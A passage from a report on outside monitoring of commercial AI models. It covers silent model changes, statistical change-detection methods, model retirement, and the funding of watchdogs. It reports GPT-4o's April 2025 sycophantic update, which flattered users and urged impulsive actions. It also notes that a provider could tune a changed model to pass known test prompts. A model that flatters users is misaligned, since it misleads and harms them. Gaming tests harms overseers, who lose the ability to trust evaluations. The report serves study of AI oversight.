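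Other changes concern how computers run the model. A provider can save memory and money through quantization, which means storing the weights less precisely, in 8 or 4 bits each instead of 16. Chips and software also round numbers differently, so the same weights can give slightly different results on different machines. Results can also vary slightly depending on which other customers' requests the server is handling at the same time.

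Faults at this level can be large enough for users to notice. In August and early September 2025, three bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse. InfoQ (2025) traces them to infrastructure, request routing and code compilation. At their worst, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and they went undetected for weeks, as Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues note in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026). Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of demand (quoted in Willison, 2025). A watchdog that tested Claude that August might have reported that the model had got worse. Customers were getting worse answers, but Anthropic had not retrained the model. The watchdog could at least have later checked its test dates against *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident.

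### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an updated version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic and flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked good separately, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

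Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore the previous model, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, ChatGPT's users had talked to the old model, the new model, and the new model with different instructions, all under the name GPT-4o. While OpenAI was switching versions, two people who asked the same question at the same moment could have been answered by different models.

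A watchdog that tested in mid-April and again in mid-May would have missed the episode. One that tested on 26 April would have got an alarming result that nobody could reproduce on the 30th, and would have had trouble proving that its method wasn't at fault. A watchdog using a dated snapshot through the API might have seen nothing even on the 26th, since OpenAI described the update as a change to ChatGPT.

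OpenAI hadn't announced the update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle. It said it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT since May 2024. That is about one every ten weeks, so at least one update would usually fall between quarterly tests. The company promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to describe their known limitations. These announcements help with deliberate changes, but they can't cover bugs the company hasn't noticed.

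Authorities in Europe and the United States ran into the same problem when they took action over Grok's sexualised images of minors. Ristea and Mavroudis say it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI deployed as a fix.

### OpenAI's fingerprint field

Some providers attach technical details to each API response. OpenAI's most specific detail is the system_fingerprint field, a code that the company says identifies the configuration that served the request. It has advised developers to treat a new code as a sign that something in the system has changed.

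Ristea and Mavroudis collected these codes from 11 March to 10 May 2026. They sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names in batches of 100, from one American account. They set the temperature to 0 and used a fixed seed (a number meant to make random choices repeatable). This gave them 11,600 observations for each name and 69,600 in total. If each name had always led to the same configuration, they would have seen one code per name.

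| Name tested | Share of responses with the commonest code | Different codes seen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 snapshot | 18.8% | 37 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 snapshot | 14.8% | 77 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 snapshot | 10.2% | 129 |
| GPT-4o, undated name | 10.4% | 137 |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 snapshot | 8.4% | 163 |
| GPT-4.1, undated name | 7.2% | 223 |

Even the dated snapshots had at least 37 codes each, but the codes do carry some information. The undated name GPT-4o shared 121 codes with the August 2024 snapshot, which fits OpenAI's documentation that the name pointed to that snapshot at the time.

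The 223 codes don't necessarily mean there were 223 versions of GPT-4.1. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the code depends on. It might change when a request reaches a different group of servers, or when engineers install a software update that doesn't affect the answers. Ristea and Mavroudis analysed only the codes and didn't check whether different codes came with different answers. They define a name as unstable if it leads to "materially different" configurations, but nobody can tell from the codes alone whether a difference is material.

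There is some evidence that behaviour was steadier than the codes suggest. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 19 OpenAI endpoints in 2025, including the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, and detected no change on any of them. This evidence is inconclusive because they covered an earlier period and their alarm ignored small changes.

A watchdog should still log the code. If none of the codes from a June test matched those from March, the watchdog would have good reason to look more closely. But logging the code may not be possible for much longer, because OpenAI has marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer Responses API.

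### Log probability tracking

Watchdogs can also do their own change detection, which means testing statistically whether an endpoint still behaves as it did before. The cheapest method so far, from a 2025 paper by Chauvin and colleagues, uses log probabilities.

Before a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A log probability is the natural logarithm of one of these probabilities, so 0.61 becomes about −0.5. Some APIs return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens along with the answer. These give more information than the answer alone. If a model's probability of answering "Yes" falls from 0.61 in March to 0.54 in April, it will still usually answer "Yes", but the log probabilities will show the change.

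Log probabilities also fluctuate because of the rounding effects described above. GPT-4.1 returned slightly different values each time it received the same letter, so a tester can't just check whether two values match. The method compares averages instead:

1. Send the letter "x" to the endpoint N times. Each time, ask for one token of output and the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Do the same again later.
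2. List every token that appears in any response. If a response leaves out one of these tokens, give it the lowest log probability in that response, since its real value can't be higher.
3. For each token, calculate the average log probability in the earlier responses (a) and in the later ones (b).
4. Average the absolute differences over all n tokens: S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) ÷ n.
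5. Run a permutation test. Pool all 2N responses, split them at random into two groups of N and calculate S again. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an S at least as large as the real one.

Suppose only two tokens appear. The average for one falls from −0.50 to −0.62, and the average for the other rises from −1.20 to −1.02. The differences are 0.12 and 0.18, so S is 0.15. If the endpoint has not changed, the earlier and later responses are interchangeable, and random splits of them should quite often give an S this large. If only 3 splits in 1,000 do, the p-value is 0.003 and the tester concludes that the endpoint has changed.

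To test how small a change the method could detect, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models. They trained some a little further, removed some weights from others, and added random noise to the rest. They measured success by AUC, which here is the chance that comparing a model with an altered version gives a larger S than comparing it with itself. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1.

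Log probability tracking scored 0.915. Asking the model 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and comparing its accuracy scored 0.878, and an earlier method that compares longer answers to 25 prompts scored 0.670. The margins of error for the first two scores overlap, so log probability tracking may not be more accurate than the algebra questions. But at GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 with log probability tracking, against $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the longer answers. A project called DailyBench, which ran a set of standard tests on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

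The $0.14 pays for one request an hour, so collecting two groups of ten requests to compare takes 20 hours. Averaging would probably hide a fault that lasted an hour or two.

The team then monitored 189 real endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It had asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, but two said they couldn't share details and two didn't reply, so nobody confirmed that the method was right. At least one of the 37 was probably trivial, because the tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same.

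The main limit on this kind of check is that few endpoints return log probabilities. Of the 710 endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, 164 (23%) did. Providers can also hinder the check unintentionally. In September 2025, requests for GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter began to require at least 16 output tokens, which makes the check more expensive, although OpenAI's own API still allowed a single output token.

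The method also doesn't show what changed, and it may miss the changes that matter most to a safety watchdog. Chauvin and colleagues think the vast majority of realistic changes would affect the first token of the response. This is plausible for retraining, which usually alters all the weights, but less so for a new filter on questions about self-harm, which shouldn't be triggered by the letter "x".

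### The false-alarm problem

A 5% threshold suits a study that makes a single comparison. A watchdog that makes one every hour, or 8,760 a year, should expect about 438 false alarms a year from an endpoint that never changes. If it responded to each with the four-language test costed earlier, at about $2,000 a time on GPT-6.2 Astra, it would waste nearly $900,000 a year.

The natural remedy is a much stricter threshold. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year at about 5%, the watchdog would have to divide 5% by the year's 8,760 tests and act only on p-values below roughly 0.000006. The permutation test can't produce a p-value that small with ten responses in each group. There are 184,756 ways to split 20 responses into two groups of ten, and swapping the two groups leaves S unchanged, so the lowest possible p-value is 2/184,756, or about 0.00001. The watchdog would need larger groups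 or fewer tests.

Chauvin and colleagues used a different rule for the real endpoints. Every hour they compared the latest 24 responses with the previous 24, and they recorded a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. This rule excludes nearly all ordinary noise, but also small changes. An S of 1 means the tokens' probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The method could detect a single step of further training in the laboratory, but it was much less sensitive on the real endpoints, so finding no changes at OpenAI rules out only large ones.

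A small watchdog could test once a day at a 1% threshold and repeat the test with fresh responses after any alarm. If the endpoint never changed, the first test would still raise about four false alarms a year, but the second test would confirm one only about once in 27 years, assuming the tests are independent. A real change would normally still be there for the second test. The watchdog could then save its money for the full set of safety conversations, which it needs anyway to learn whether the change made the model better or worse.

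### Detecting changes from text alone

A method called B3IT is designed for endpoints that return only text, as most do. At temperature 0, a model picks the most likely token, so most prompts get the same first token every time. B3IT uses what Chauvin and colleagues call border inputs, prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are nearly tied. For these prompts, rounding noise makes the first token vary from run to run. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, and then the first token stops varying.

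The tester finds border inputs by trying many one-token prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. The tester then sends each border input 50 times to record the normal mix of answers. For each later check, the tester sends five border inputs three times each and compares the answers with the recorded mix.

Three responses per border input is a very small sample. If an input gives each of two tokens half the time, its three responses will all match by chance one time in four. But this will happen for all five border inputs in only about one check in a thousand.

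B3IT detected altered versions of nine open models with an AUC of 0.9, and hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The best earlier text-only method scored 0.61 at a similar cost, and reaching 0.88 with it cost $67 a year.

The team also monitored 53 real endpoints for 23 days and found eight changes, counting only those that lasted at least four days. The public changelog of the hosting company Together AI confirmed one of them. In an entry dated 29 January 2026, the company reported that it had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model. A watchdog that didn't read the changelog would have kept publishing results under the wrong model's name.

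These results mostly cover cheap models. The team also searched for border inputs on a larger set of 131 endpoints, but left out the expensive ones, and found at least one on up to 78% of the rest. Models that reason before answering are harder to test because B3IT needs to see the first thing the model writes. It failed on two Amazon endpoints that hid the reasoning. OpenAI also hides its models' reasoning, so B3IT may not work on some of the models that watchdogs most want to test.

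Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, address the narrower question of whether a hosting company is really running the open-weight model it advertises. The tester needs a trusted copy of the model, and for each of 100 ordinary prompts collects one answer from the host and 100 from the trusted copy. The tester scores each answer by how unexpected its words are according to the trusted copy, then notes where the host's answer ranks among the other 100. If the two models are the same, the host's answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so the ranks from the 100 prompts should be evenly spread. If they bunch together, the host is probably running something else.

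The prompts look like normal traffic and the host sees each one only once, so a dishonest host would struggle to recognise the test and send it to the genuine model. Zhu and colleagues measured how often the test detected a substitution, averaged over cases in which the host swapped anything from none to all of its answers. The test scored between 0.86 and 0.90 when the host had secretly added a jailbreaking system prompt, and between 0.39 and 0.64 for models compressed to 4 bits. For 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral it scored only about 0.05, which is what false alarms alone would produce.

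Failing to detect 8-bit compression may not matter much. If the test can't distinguish the compressed model from the original using 100 prompts, a watchdog's results for the two will probably be similar. But compression could double the rate of a failure that occurs once in a thousand conversations without changing the test's result. The test would help a watchdog that reaches open models through a broker, but it can't check GPT, Claude or Gemini, because outsiders can't get a trusted copy to compare against.

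Any test that relies on a model's answers can fail if the provider knows the prompts, because it could change the model and tune the new version to give the old answers to them. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest publishing some test prompts, so that others can repeat the check, and keeping a changing set private. If the answers change on the private prompts but not on the public ones, the provider may have adapted to the test. They also suggest spreading requests over different accounts and locations to blend in with normal users, though that could conflict with the companies' rules on registration and account sharing.

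### What hardware attestation would prove

Hardware attestation would give the watchdog a signed certificate, so it wouldn't have to infer from the answers whether the model had changed. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware designed to stop even the machine's operator from tampering with what happens inside. When the model starts, the system records a hash of the weights and settings, then signs each answer with a key that the hardware ties to that hash. The watchdog could confirm, without seeing the weights, that an answer in June came from exactly the configuration it had tested in March.

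A certificate would prove that the configuration was the same, but not that it was safe. It would also cover only what the provider chose to put inside the protected area, so the provider could change a filter or router that ran elsewhere without affecting the certificate. A certificate for the whole configuration might also change too often to be useful. If every software update counted, a model name with 223 fingerprints could end up with hundreds of certificates. Separate hashes for the weights, the system prompt and the filters would be more helpful, because a watchdog could then ignore routine maintenance and rerun its tests when the weights changed.

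An outsider can't set this up, because the provider has to buy suitable hardware, run the model on it, manage the keys and issue the certificates. Ristea and Mavroudis say that the key management this would require doesn't yet exist for AI systems. They also warn that attestation doesn't protect against a provider that controls the whole attestation system. They think attestation suits cases in which a company has a reason to cooperate, such as satisfying a regulator. A small watchdog can give a company little reason to cooperate.

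Zero-knowledge proofs are a possible alternative. They let a provider prove mathematically, without revealing the model, that a particular model produced an answer. They also need the provider's cooperation and are slow. Chauvin and colleagues' 2025 paper mentions one system that took several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

### When the company retires the model

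Knowing the exact version doesn't help a watchdog repeat a test once the company has withdrawn the model. OpenAI lists each model as active, deprecated or shut down. A deprecated model still works, but OpenAI has announced when it will shut the model down. For example, it gave six months' notice for an image model due to shut down on 1 December 2026. OpenAI also withdraws dated snapshots. A 2026 *Deprecation notice* that it emailed to customers set 23 July as the last day for several of them, including two search models from March 2025 that a watchdog might have used to study answers based on web pages.

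Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, measured how much published research depends on closed models that companies can withdraw. They used a language model to extract the names of the models used in 74,029 papers on language processing, then matched those names with the companies' retirement dates. Of these papers, 20,575 used at least one closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 71.6% of that group relied on at least one deprecated version, and 34.3% relied on at least one that the company had already shut down.

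The first figure overstates the problem, because some of the deprecated models still worked. The second counts any paper with at least one unavailable model, even if its other experiments could still run. In 1,348 papers, or 6.6%, every closed model was unavailable. The team also had to infer many retirement dates from general names like "GPT-4", because only 14% of mentions gave an exact snapshot. For the other 86%, a reader can't be sure which version the researchers used, even if every version is still available.

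AI companies can retire a model before a journal publishes a study of it. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) found that in 42% of cases the model had been retired before the paper came out or was due to be retired within two years. A third of the papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared after Anthropic had withdrawn it. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and scheduled its retirement for 11 December 2026, 16 months later. A university watchdog that waits for peer review may therefore warn the public about a model that is no longer available.

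Open-weight models don't completely avoid this. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) tested eight of them through a commercial service, which withdrew four within ten weeks. Another model, from DeepSeek, had never returned a successful answer. Sarkar later suspected that his software had given up too soon, but by then the service had retired the model, so he couldn't check. Someone with enough computing power could still download the weights and run these models, but one of the eight has 675 billion weights, far too many for an ordinary office computer.

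Michaelov and colleagues think a company could largely solve the problem for its closed models by letting customers choose an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable period, and giving assurances that outsiders could trust. They knew of no company that did all three.

### What to record and archive

A watchdog can keep enough evidence for other people to interpret its results after a company changes or retires the model. Dong and colleagues propose a checklist for research papers that covers the access route, the model's retirement status, plans for when the model is gone, and usage and cost. Sarkar recommends keeping the raw output of every run and the date of measurement. A watchdog that monitors models over several years needs to record somewhat more than this.

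| What to keep | Why it helps later |
|---|---|
| The exact model name requested, and any name or fingerprint in the response | Narrows down which version answered |
| The route (app, company API, cloud service or broker), region and account type | The same name can lead to different systems |
| The date and time of every request | Can be matched with incident reports and changelogs |
| The full prompts, system prompt and settings, including search and memory | Lets someone repeat the test |
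| Every raw answer, including errors and refusals | Allows new grading after the model has gone |
| The grading instructions, the judge model's version and any human corrections | Separates changes in grading from changes in the model |
| Saved copies of the company's changelog, status page and retirement schedule | Companies can edit these pages |
| The number of requests and the cost | Helps others plan a repeat |

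The raw answers are the most valuable item, because nobody can collect them again. SpeechMap could change its judge and regrade its whole collection only because it had kept the raw answers. Some answers, such as working overdose instructions, are too dangerous to publish. A watchdog can store these securely and publish the hash of the file, so that it can prove later that it hasn't altered the answers.

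It also makes sense to run a quick change-detection check at the start and end of each round of testing. If the two checks give different results, the model may have changed during the round, and the watchdog shouldn't combine that round's test results into a single failure rate.

An open-weight model that the watchdog runs on its own computer can serve as a control. The watchdog gives it the same prompts and grades its answers the same way every time. If the control's failure rate rises from 10% to 15%, the likely cause is the grading or another part of the testing setup, because the model's weights haven't changed. Michaelov and colleagues recommend keeping a copy of the weights, since the public download may disappear, and recording the hardware and software, which can also affect the answers.

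When a company announces that it will retire a model, the watchdog should test the old model and its replacement in the same week with the same prompts. If the old model fails in 8% of conversations and the new one in 5%, the watchdog can report a drop of three percentage points at the changeover and continue its record from there. If it waits until the old model has gone, it can't separate the effect of the new model from the effect of changes to its own testing since the last round. An overlapping test costs about twice as much as a normal one, and the company chooses the deadline, so the watchdog needs money in reserve.

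## Who pays for outside monitoring of AI models?

A watchdog usually spends more on staff than on running tests. In the earlier example, testing five models every quarter cost about $24,000 a year. The Berlin nonprofit AlgorithmWatch spends more than twice that to employ one person. Staff write the prompts, check the grading, answer lawyers and publish the results. At the organisations that publish their accounts, foundations and wealthy donors pay for most of this, often for only a year or two at a time.

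### Accounts from small to large

AI Trace, about as small as a funded project gets, builds a database of records about individual companies for lawmakers and researchers to cite. Its costs are similar to a model tester's, although it isn't one, because it repeatedly runs AI models over a large collection and has people check the results. *AI Trace*, its funding request on Manifund, a site where donors fund charitable projects, gives a lean budget of $125,000 for twelve months, $79,000 of it for non-salary costs. A run over the whole collection costs $52 to $150, so even weekly runs would cost less than $8,000 a year.

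The request covers only four months of direct costs (model use, contract engineering and stipends for volunteer checkers) and leaves out the founder's pay. If nobody else pays the founder, the founder is in effect one of the project's main funders.

AlgorithmWatch is mid-sized, with an average of 27 employees in 2025. Its income that year was €2.01 million, 96% of it from grants by foundations and other nonprofits, according to AlgorithmWatch's *financial statement as at 31.12.2025* (2026). Donations brought in €35,379, and lectures and studies €2,435. The organization made a loss of €10,026, after a surplus of €340,658 the year before.

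AlgorithmWatch's balance sheet gives some idea of how far ahead it could plan. At the end of 2025, the organisation held €383,605 in grants it had received but not yet spent, about half as much as a year earlier, while its staff costs had risen by 30%. Unspent grants count as debt because the organisation still owes funders the work or the money. All of this debt fell due within a year, but the office lease runs until March 2030. AlgorithmWatch also had €603,812 in reserves, enough for about three and a half months at its 2025 rate of spending. Its position could have been better than this if funders had promised money they hadn't yet paid.

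Replacing the 2025 grants with small contributions would take about 32,000 supporters paying €5 a month, the membership rate given in AlgorithmWatch's *Annual Report 2024* (2026). The organisation's newsletter had 8,300 subscribers at the end of 2024. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, has had much more success with individual donors. It raised €473,542 from them in 2025, about a quarter of its income, and Bits of Freedom's *Supporters & finances* attributes the growth in donations to media coverage and fundraising campaigns. A group that mostly publishes failure rates would probably find it harder to attract as many supporters.

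Epoch AI, a research nonprofit whose projects include running benchmarks on AI models, is much larger. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists gifts of $70,000 or more, and those with published amounts total about $50 million since June 2022. Almost 96% of that money came from one foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The foundation's main grants arrived 10 to 18 months apart, and the latest, in October 2026, was for $22.7 million.

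Some evaluators that work with AI companies also get large donations. METR, which assesses whether developers could lose control of AI agents, announced in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) that it had received about $17 million through donors organised by TED, the conference organisation. But its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that fundraising limits its hiring to some degree because AI companies offer such high pay. Small watchdogs have far less money to recruit from the same pool of people.

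### What each source of income pays for

| Source | Size in published examples | How long it tends to last | Work it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations | €1.9 million a year in total at AlgorithmWatch; $22.7 million in one grant to Epoch AI | Months to a year or two, then renewal | New projects, and general support for established organisations |
| Wealthy individuals | $100,000 to $600,000 per gift at Epoch AI | Often a single gift | Whatever the donor thinks important |
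| Small supporters | €35,379 a year at AlgorithmWatch; €473,542 at Bits of Freedom | Steady at Bits of Freedom, less so at AlgorithmWatch | Public campaigns |
| Governments | A small part of METR's income | The length of the contract or grant | Questions that a regulator needs answered |
| Company fees | Amounts rarely published | One job at a time, unless a law requires regular audits | Tests that the company wants done |
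| Investors | Depends on how much the start-up could earn | Until they want a return | Services that can be sold |
| Subscriptions | Depends on the number of business customers | As long as customers renew | Data that helps a business make decisions |
| Volunteers' own money | The unpaid time of AI Trace's founder | Until the volunteer runs out of time or savings | Cheap, automated tests |

Some of the wealthy donors work for the companies whose models are being tested. Transluce, an American evaluator, got 38% of its 2025 revenue from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) considers such ties widespread.

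Company fees can support public work indirectly. Epoch AI has done paid or contract work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, among others. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants and uses any profit mainly to subsidise its public research. Fees may also become more regular, since Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). But the auditor checks whether the company complies with the law, and a company has little reason to pay an outsider to look for embarrassing answers from a product it already sells.

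Investors and subscribers put different pressures on a watchdog. Gray Swan's public tracker depends partly on the company's other sales, and the tracker would be an obvious thing to cut if those sales fell. A subscription business needs customers who can use its data. Advertisers had a use for NewsGuard's ratings, but it is harder to think of a business that would pay every month to learn whether chatbots send voters to the right website.

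### The ICML study of who funds evaluations

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examined how concentrated this funding is for one kind of test. The researchers collected all 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models and how they tested them. They traced each evaluation to the organisation that did it and to that organisation's funders.

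The developers did 68% of the evaluations themselves, and outsiders did the remaining 166 or so. The same few outside evaluators appeared in several developers' cards, and in some cases a developer funded an evaluator it relied on. The money came repeatedly from a small set of foundations, companies and governments, and it was significantly more concentrated than chance would explain. This fits with Brundage and colleagues' January 2026 finding that there were only a small number of specialised private evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research.

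The 68% is a share of evaluations, not of money or effort, so a quick benchmark run counts as much as a long investigation. The team could trace only the funding that evaluators and funders had disclosed.

More importantly for watchdogs, the study covers evaluations done before release. A watchdog usually starts after the developer has published the system card, and the developer doesn't have to cite the watchdog's work later. The study would therefore normally miss projects like SpeechMap or States United's voting tests. It could be missing a lot of work. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* looked at tests for problems such as bias and privacy violations, and compared 186 release reports from companies with 248 third-party sources.

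Nobody seems to have made a similar map of watchdogs' funding, and estimates for neighbouring fields may not apply to them. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter essay, estimates that Good Ventures, the main source of Coefficient Giving's money, has supplied 30% to 40% of all tracked funding for AI safety research. European watchdogs often rely on other foundations. AI Forensics, a European group that investigates platforms' algorithms, lists Luminate, Mozilla and Civitates among its partners on its *About us* page. The European AI & Society Fund's *Annual report 2025* describes a pool of 17 funders that supported 60 organisations that year. A European watchdog may therefore be unaffected if Coefficient Giving changes its plans, but still depend on a few foundations that know one another and could change priorities together.

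### Why continuous monitoring is hard to fund

Foundations like to fund projects that have an end date and produce a new result. Founders Pledge, which directs donations from entrepreneurs, describes a $200,000 grant to Apart Research for a six-month task force. Apart was to test models for manipulation before the EU's AI Office gained new enforcement powers in August. The deadline made the case for the grant easy to understand, but it also gave the funder a natural point to stop funding the work.

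Other calls for proposals leave little room for routine testing. In 2026 ten foundations offered $10 million for "innovative", community-led American projects in education, work and the arts, according to Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals*. A watchdog asking the same chatbots the same questions for a fourth year would struggle to show that its work was innovative.

Monitoring also often finds nothing new. Suppose one quarterly round in five finds a change worth reporting, and the rounds are independent. The chance that all four rounds in a year find nothing is 0.8⁴, or 41%. A funder that gives one-year grants and judges them by the headlines they produce would see nothing from about two in five grants, even if the watchdogs did everything right.

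Monitoring rounds that find nothing new are still needed to recognise a later change. Before three German state elections in 2024, AlgorithmWatch collected 598,717 chatbot answers to 817 prompts. On 28 August, Microsoft's Copilot went from answering nearly all of AlgorithmWatch's questions about candidates to blocking more than 80% of them. AlgorithmWatch could date the change because it had answers from before and after. If it had started in September, it would have known only that Copilot refused most of the questions. This project was also tied to an election date, which gives a funder a reason to pay now and a good idea of when the work will end, whereas monitoring what chatbots tell people about self-harm has no such date.

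A gap in funding also does lasting damage, because a watchdog may never be able to test the models it missed. Costs continue even when the watchdog finds nothing new, because APIs change, scripts break and somebody has to recheck the AI judge.

Some funders pay for continuing work. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $2.74 million in March 2026 for a public tracker of data centres, and $600,000 in July for computing costs. The European AI & Society Fund offers flexible grants. But Epoch AI had already received large grants for almost four years when it got the tracker grant. A new watchdog usually has to prove itself through short projects first, and funding for those may not cover the continuous record that would show a funder what it can do.

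### What happens when a large funder leaves

The harm from losing a funder depends mainly on that funder's share of the budget. Bits of Freedom lost a major corporate donor in 2025, and its income from companies fell by 49%, to €57,167. Its total income still rose slightly, because companies had supplied only about 6% of the total the year before and foundations increased their giving by 23%.

Losing a funder could hurt a watchdog with four staff much more. AlgorithmWatch's running costs, excluding money it passes on to others, are about €71,000 per employee, so a team of four at the same rate would cost €284,000 a year. If one foundation paid 60% of that and then left, the team would be short by €14,200 a month. A reserve of three months' costs, or €71,000, would cover the gap for five months. After that, the team would have €113,600 a year, enough for one or two people.

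Five months is a short time to find a new funder, apply and wait for an answer, particularly if a foundation considers applications only once or twice a year. AI Forensics, which has a team of 14, lists a head of fundraising and advocacy. In a team of four, the person writing applications is probably also the one who runs the tests or checks the grades, so the monitoring may suffer before anyone loses a job. Staff who see the reserve shrinking may also leave early for an AI company that pays more.

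The watchdog would probably lose its staff before it ran out of money for prompts. A quarterly test of five models costs less than a tenth of this team's original budget, and a remaining employee could keep sending the questions for some time. But the watchdog might still have to stop publishing if nobody was left to review the answers or deal with a company's complaints.

A funder is even harder to replace when many organisations lose it at once. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 ended about $32 million a year in AI safety grants, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. The groups that lost this money then had to apply to the same remaining foundations. The essay concludes that funding became more concentrated afterwards.

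### Separating payment from the choice of evaluator

AI companies have far more money than foundations, but an evaluator that depends on a company's fees may avoid upsetting that company. Several proposals would therefore make companies pay without letting them choose who tests them. These proposals would mostly fund evaluators that test by agreement with the company, so a watchdog needs to know whether it could qualify without an invitation.

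*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes that companies that opt in pay fees to fund private auditors. A federal clearinghouse would accredit the auditors, oversee them and assign them to companies. An auditor would have less reason to please a developer, because the developer couldn't rehire it or replace it with a more lenient one.

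The optional fees are the weak point. A company that dislikes tough audits can stay out, and if enough companies do, the auditors lose their income. Political pressure could be another problem. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence, and wants Congress to keep a role for those agencies in overseeing private auditors. But the clearinghouse would have direct government oversight. After NewsGuard's experience with the Federal Trade Commission, a watchdog might reasonably worry about a government office that can withdraw its accreditation.

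An uninvited watchdog could apply for accreditation under the proposal, which is meant to help new auditors enter the field. If accredited, it would earn money from audits assigned to it, but not from audits of targets it chose itself. The proposal also focuses mainly on testing before release. SpeechMap's developer would have to become a different kind of organisation to benefit.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a pooled fund. Leading AI companies might each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the time, this came to roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, similar to what large American companies pay their financial auditors. Foundations could also contribute. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, would start the fund, and an independent nonprofit would run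 it with advice from industry and civil society.

The fund would select and pay the assessors. To prevent capture, it would move them between companies after a set period, give them a protected way to report interference, and penalise companies that retaliate. Koivula and Tlaie point to the auditor Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron and overlooked signs of fraud there. Their fund would remove the direct payment that caused this conflict, but the companies could still influence it collectively by threatening to contribute less if the assessments became too harsh. A legal duty to pay would be a better safeguard than a voluntary percentage.

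A watchdog would have a somewhat better chance with this fund than with the clearinghouse. To qualify, an assessor would need a record of red teaming and strong internal security, which a university team like McGill's could probably show. It would also have to use approved methods, so a group that invents a new test because the approved ones miss something might not be paid for it. The fund could solve this by reserving a small share for monitoring that nobody has commissioned. One per cent of the smallest contribution would be $100,000, most of AI Trace's yearly budget.

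AI companies could also influence which testing methods are approved if they pay for the body that approves them. Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* recommends using only non-industry money to define "safe" and "tested". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed that the leading developers fund a standards body, which would test models they volunteer before release. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* objects that this would place the measurement inside the institutions being measured. The same could happen in a pooled fund if its contributors had a say in which tests count. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* favours a competitive market of licensed verifiers, with government setting the standards. Companies would then not control the definitions, but verifiers might still compete for their business by being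 lenient.

Public grants avoid company money because taxpayers fund them and a government agency or research council chooses the recipients. In *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024), NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, favoured more federal support for independent auditing and red teaming, such as research funding, prizes, datasets and computing power. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* lists grants to third parties as one of four ways to get evaluations developed, alongside government work, contractors and the companies themselves.

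Public grants could be the easiest funding for an uninvited watchdog to qualify for, since they don't require a company to opt in or the watchdog to hold an auditor's licence. A prize for finding a serious failure could go to a volunteer, but it would do little for a group whose tests keep finding that nothing has changed. Grants could pay for that repeated testing if they ran for several years.

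The main protection against capture would be a panel of outside experts that chooses recipients by published criteria, with grants that a minister can't cancel halfway through. Without these, a watchdog would depend on whoever is in office instead of on a company. The amounts are also uncertain. The NTIA set out a preference but no budget, and governments don't always pay even for work they need themselves. Apart Research did its tests for the EU's AI Office, but the $200,000 came from Founders Pledge.

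## Can evaluators be independent of the companies they rely on?

An evaluator can refuse a company's money and still have reasons to please the company. It may need the company's models for its next project, its staff may hope to work at the company, and its donors may own shares in the company. Third-party evaluators feel these pressures most because they work by agreement with the company, but some of the pressures also affect watchdogs that have accepted only the standard terms.

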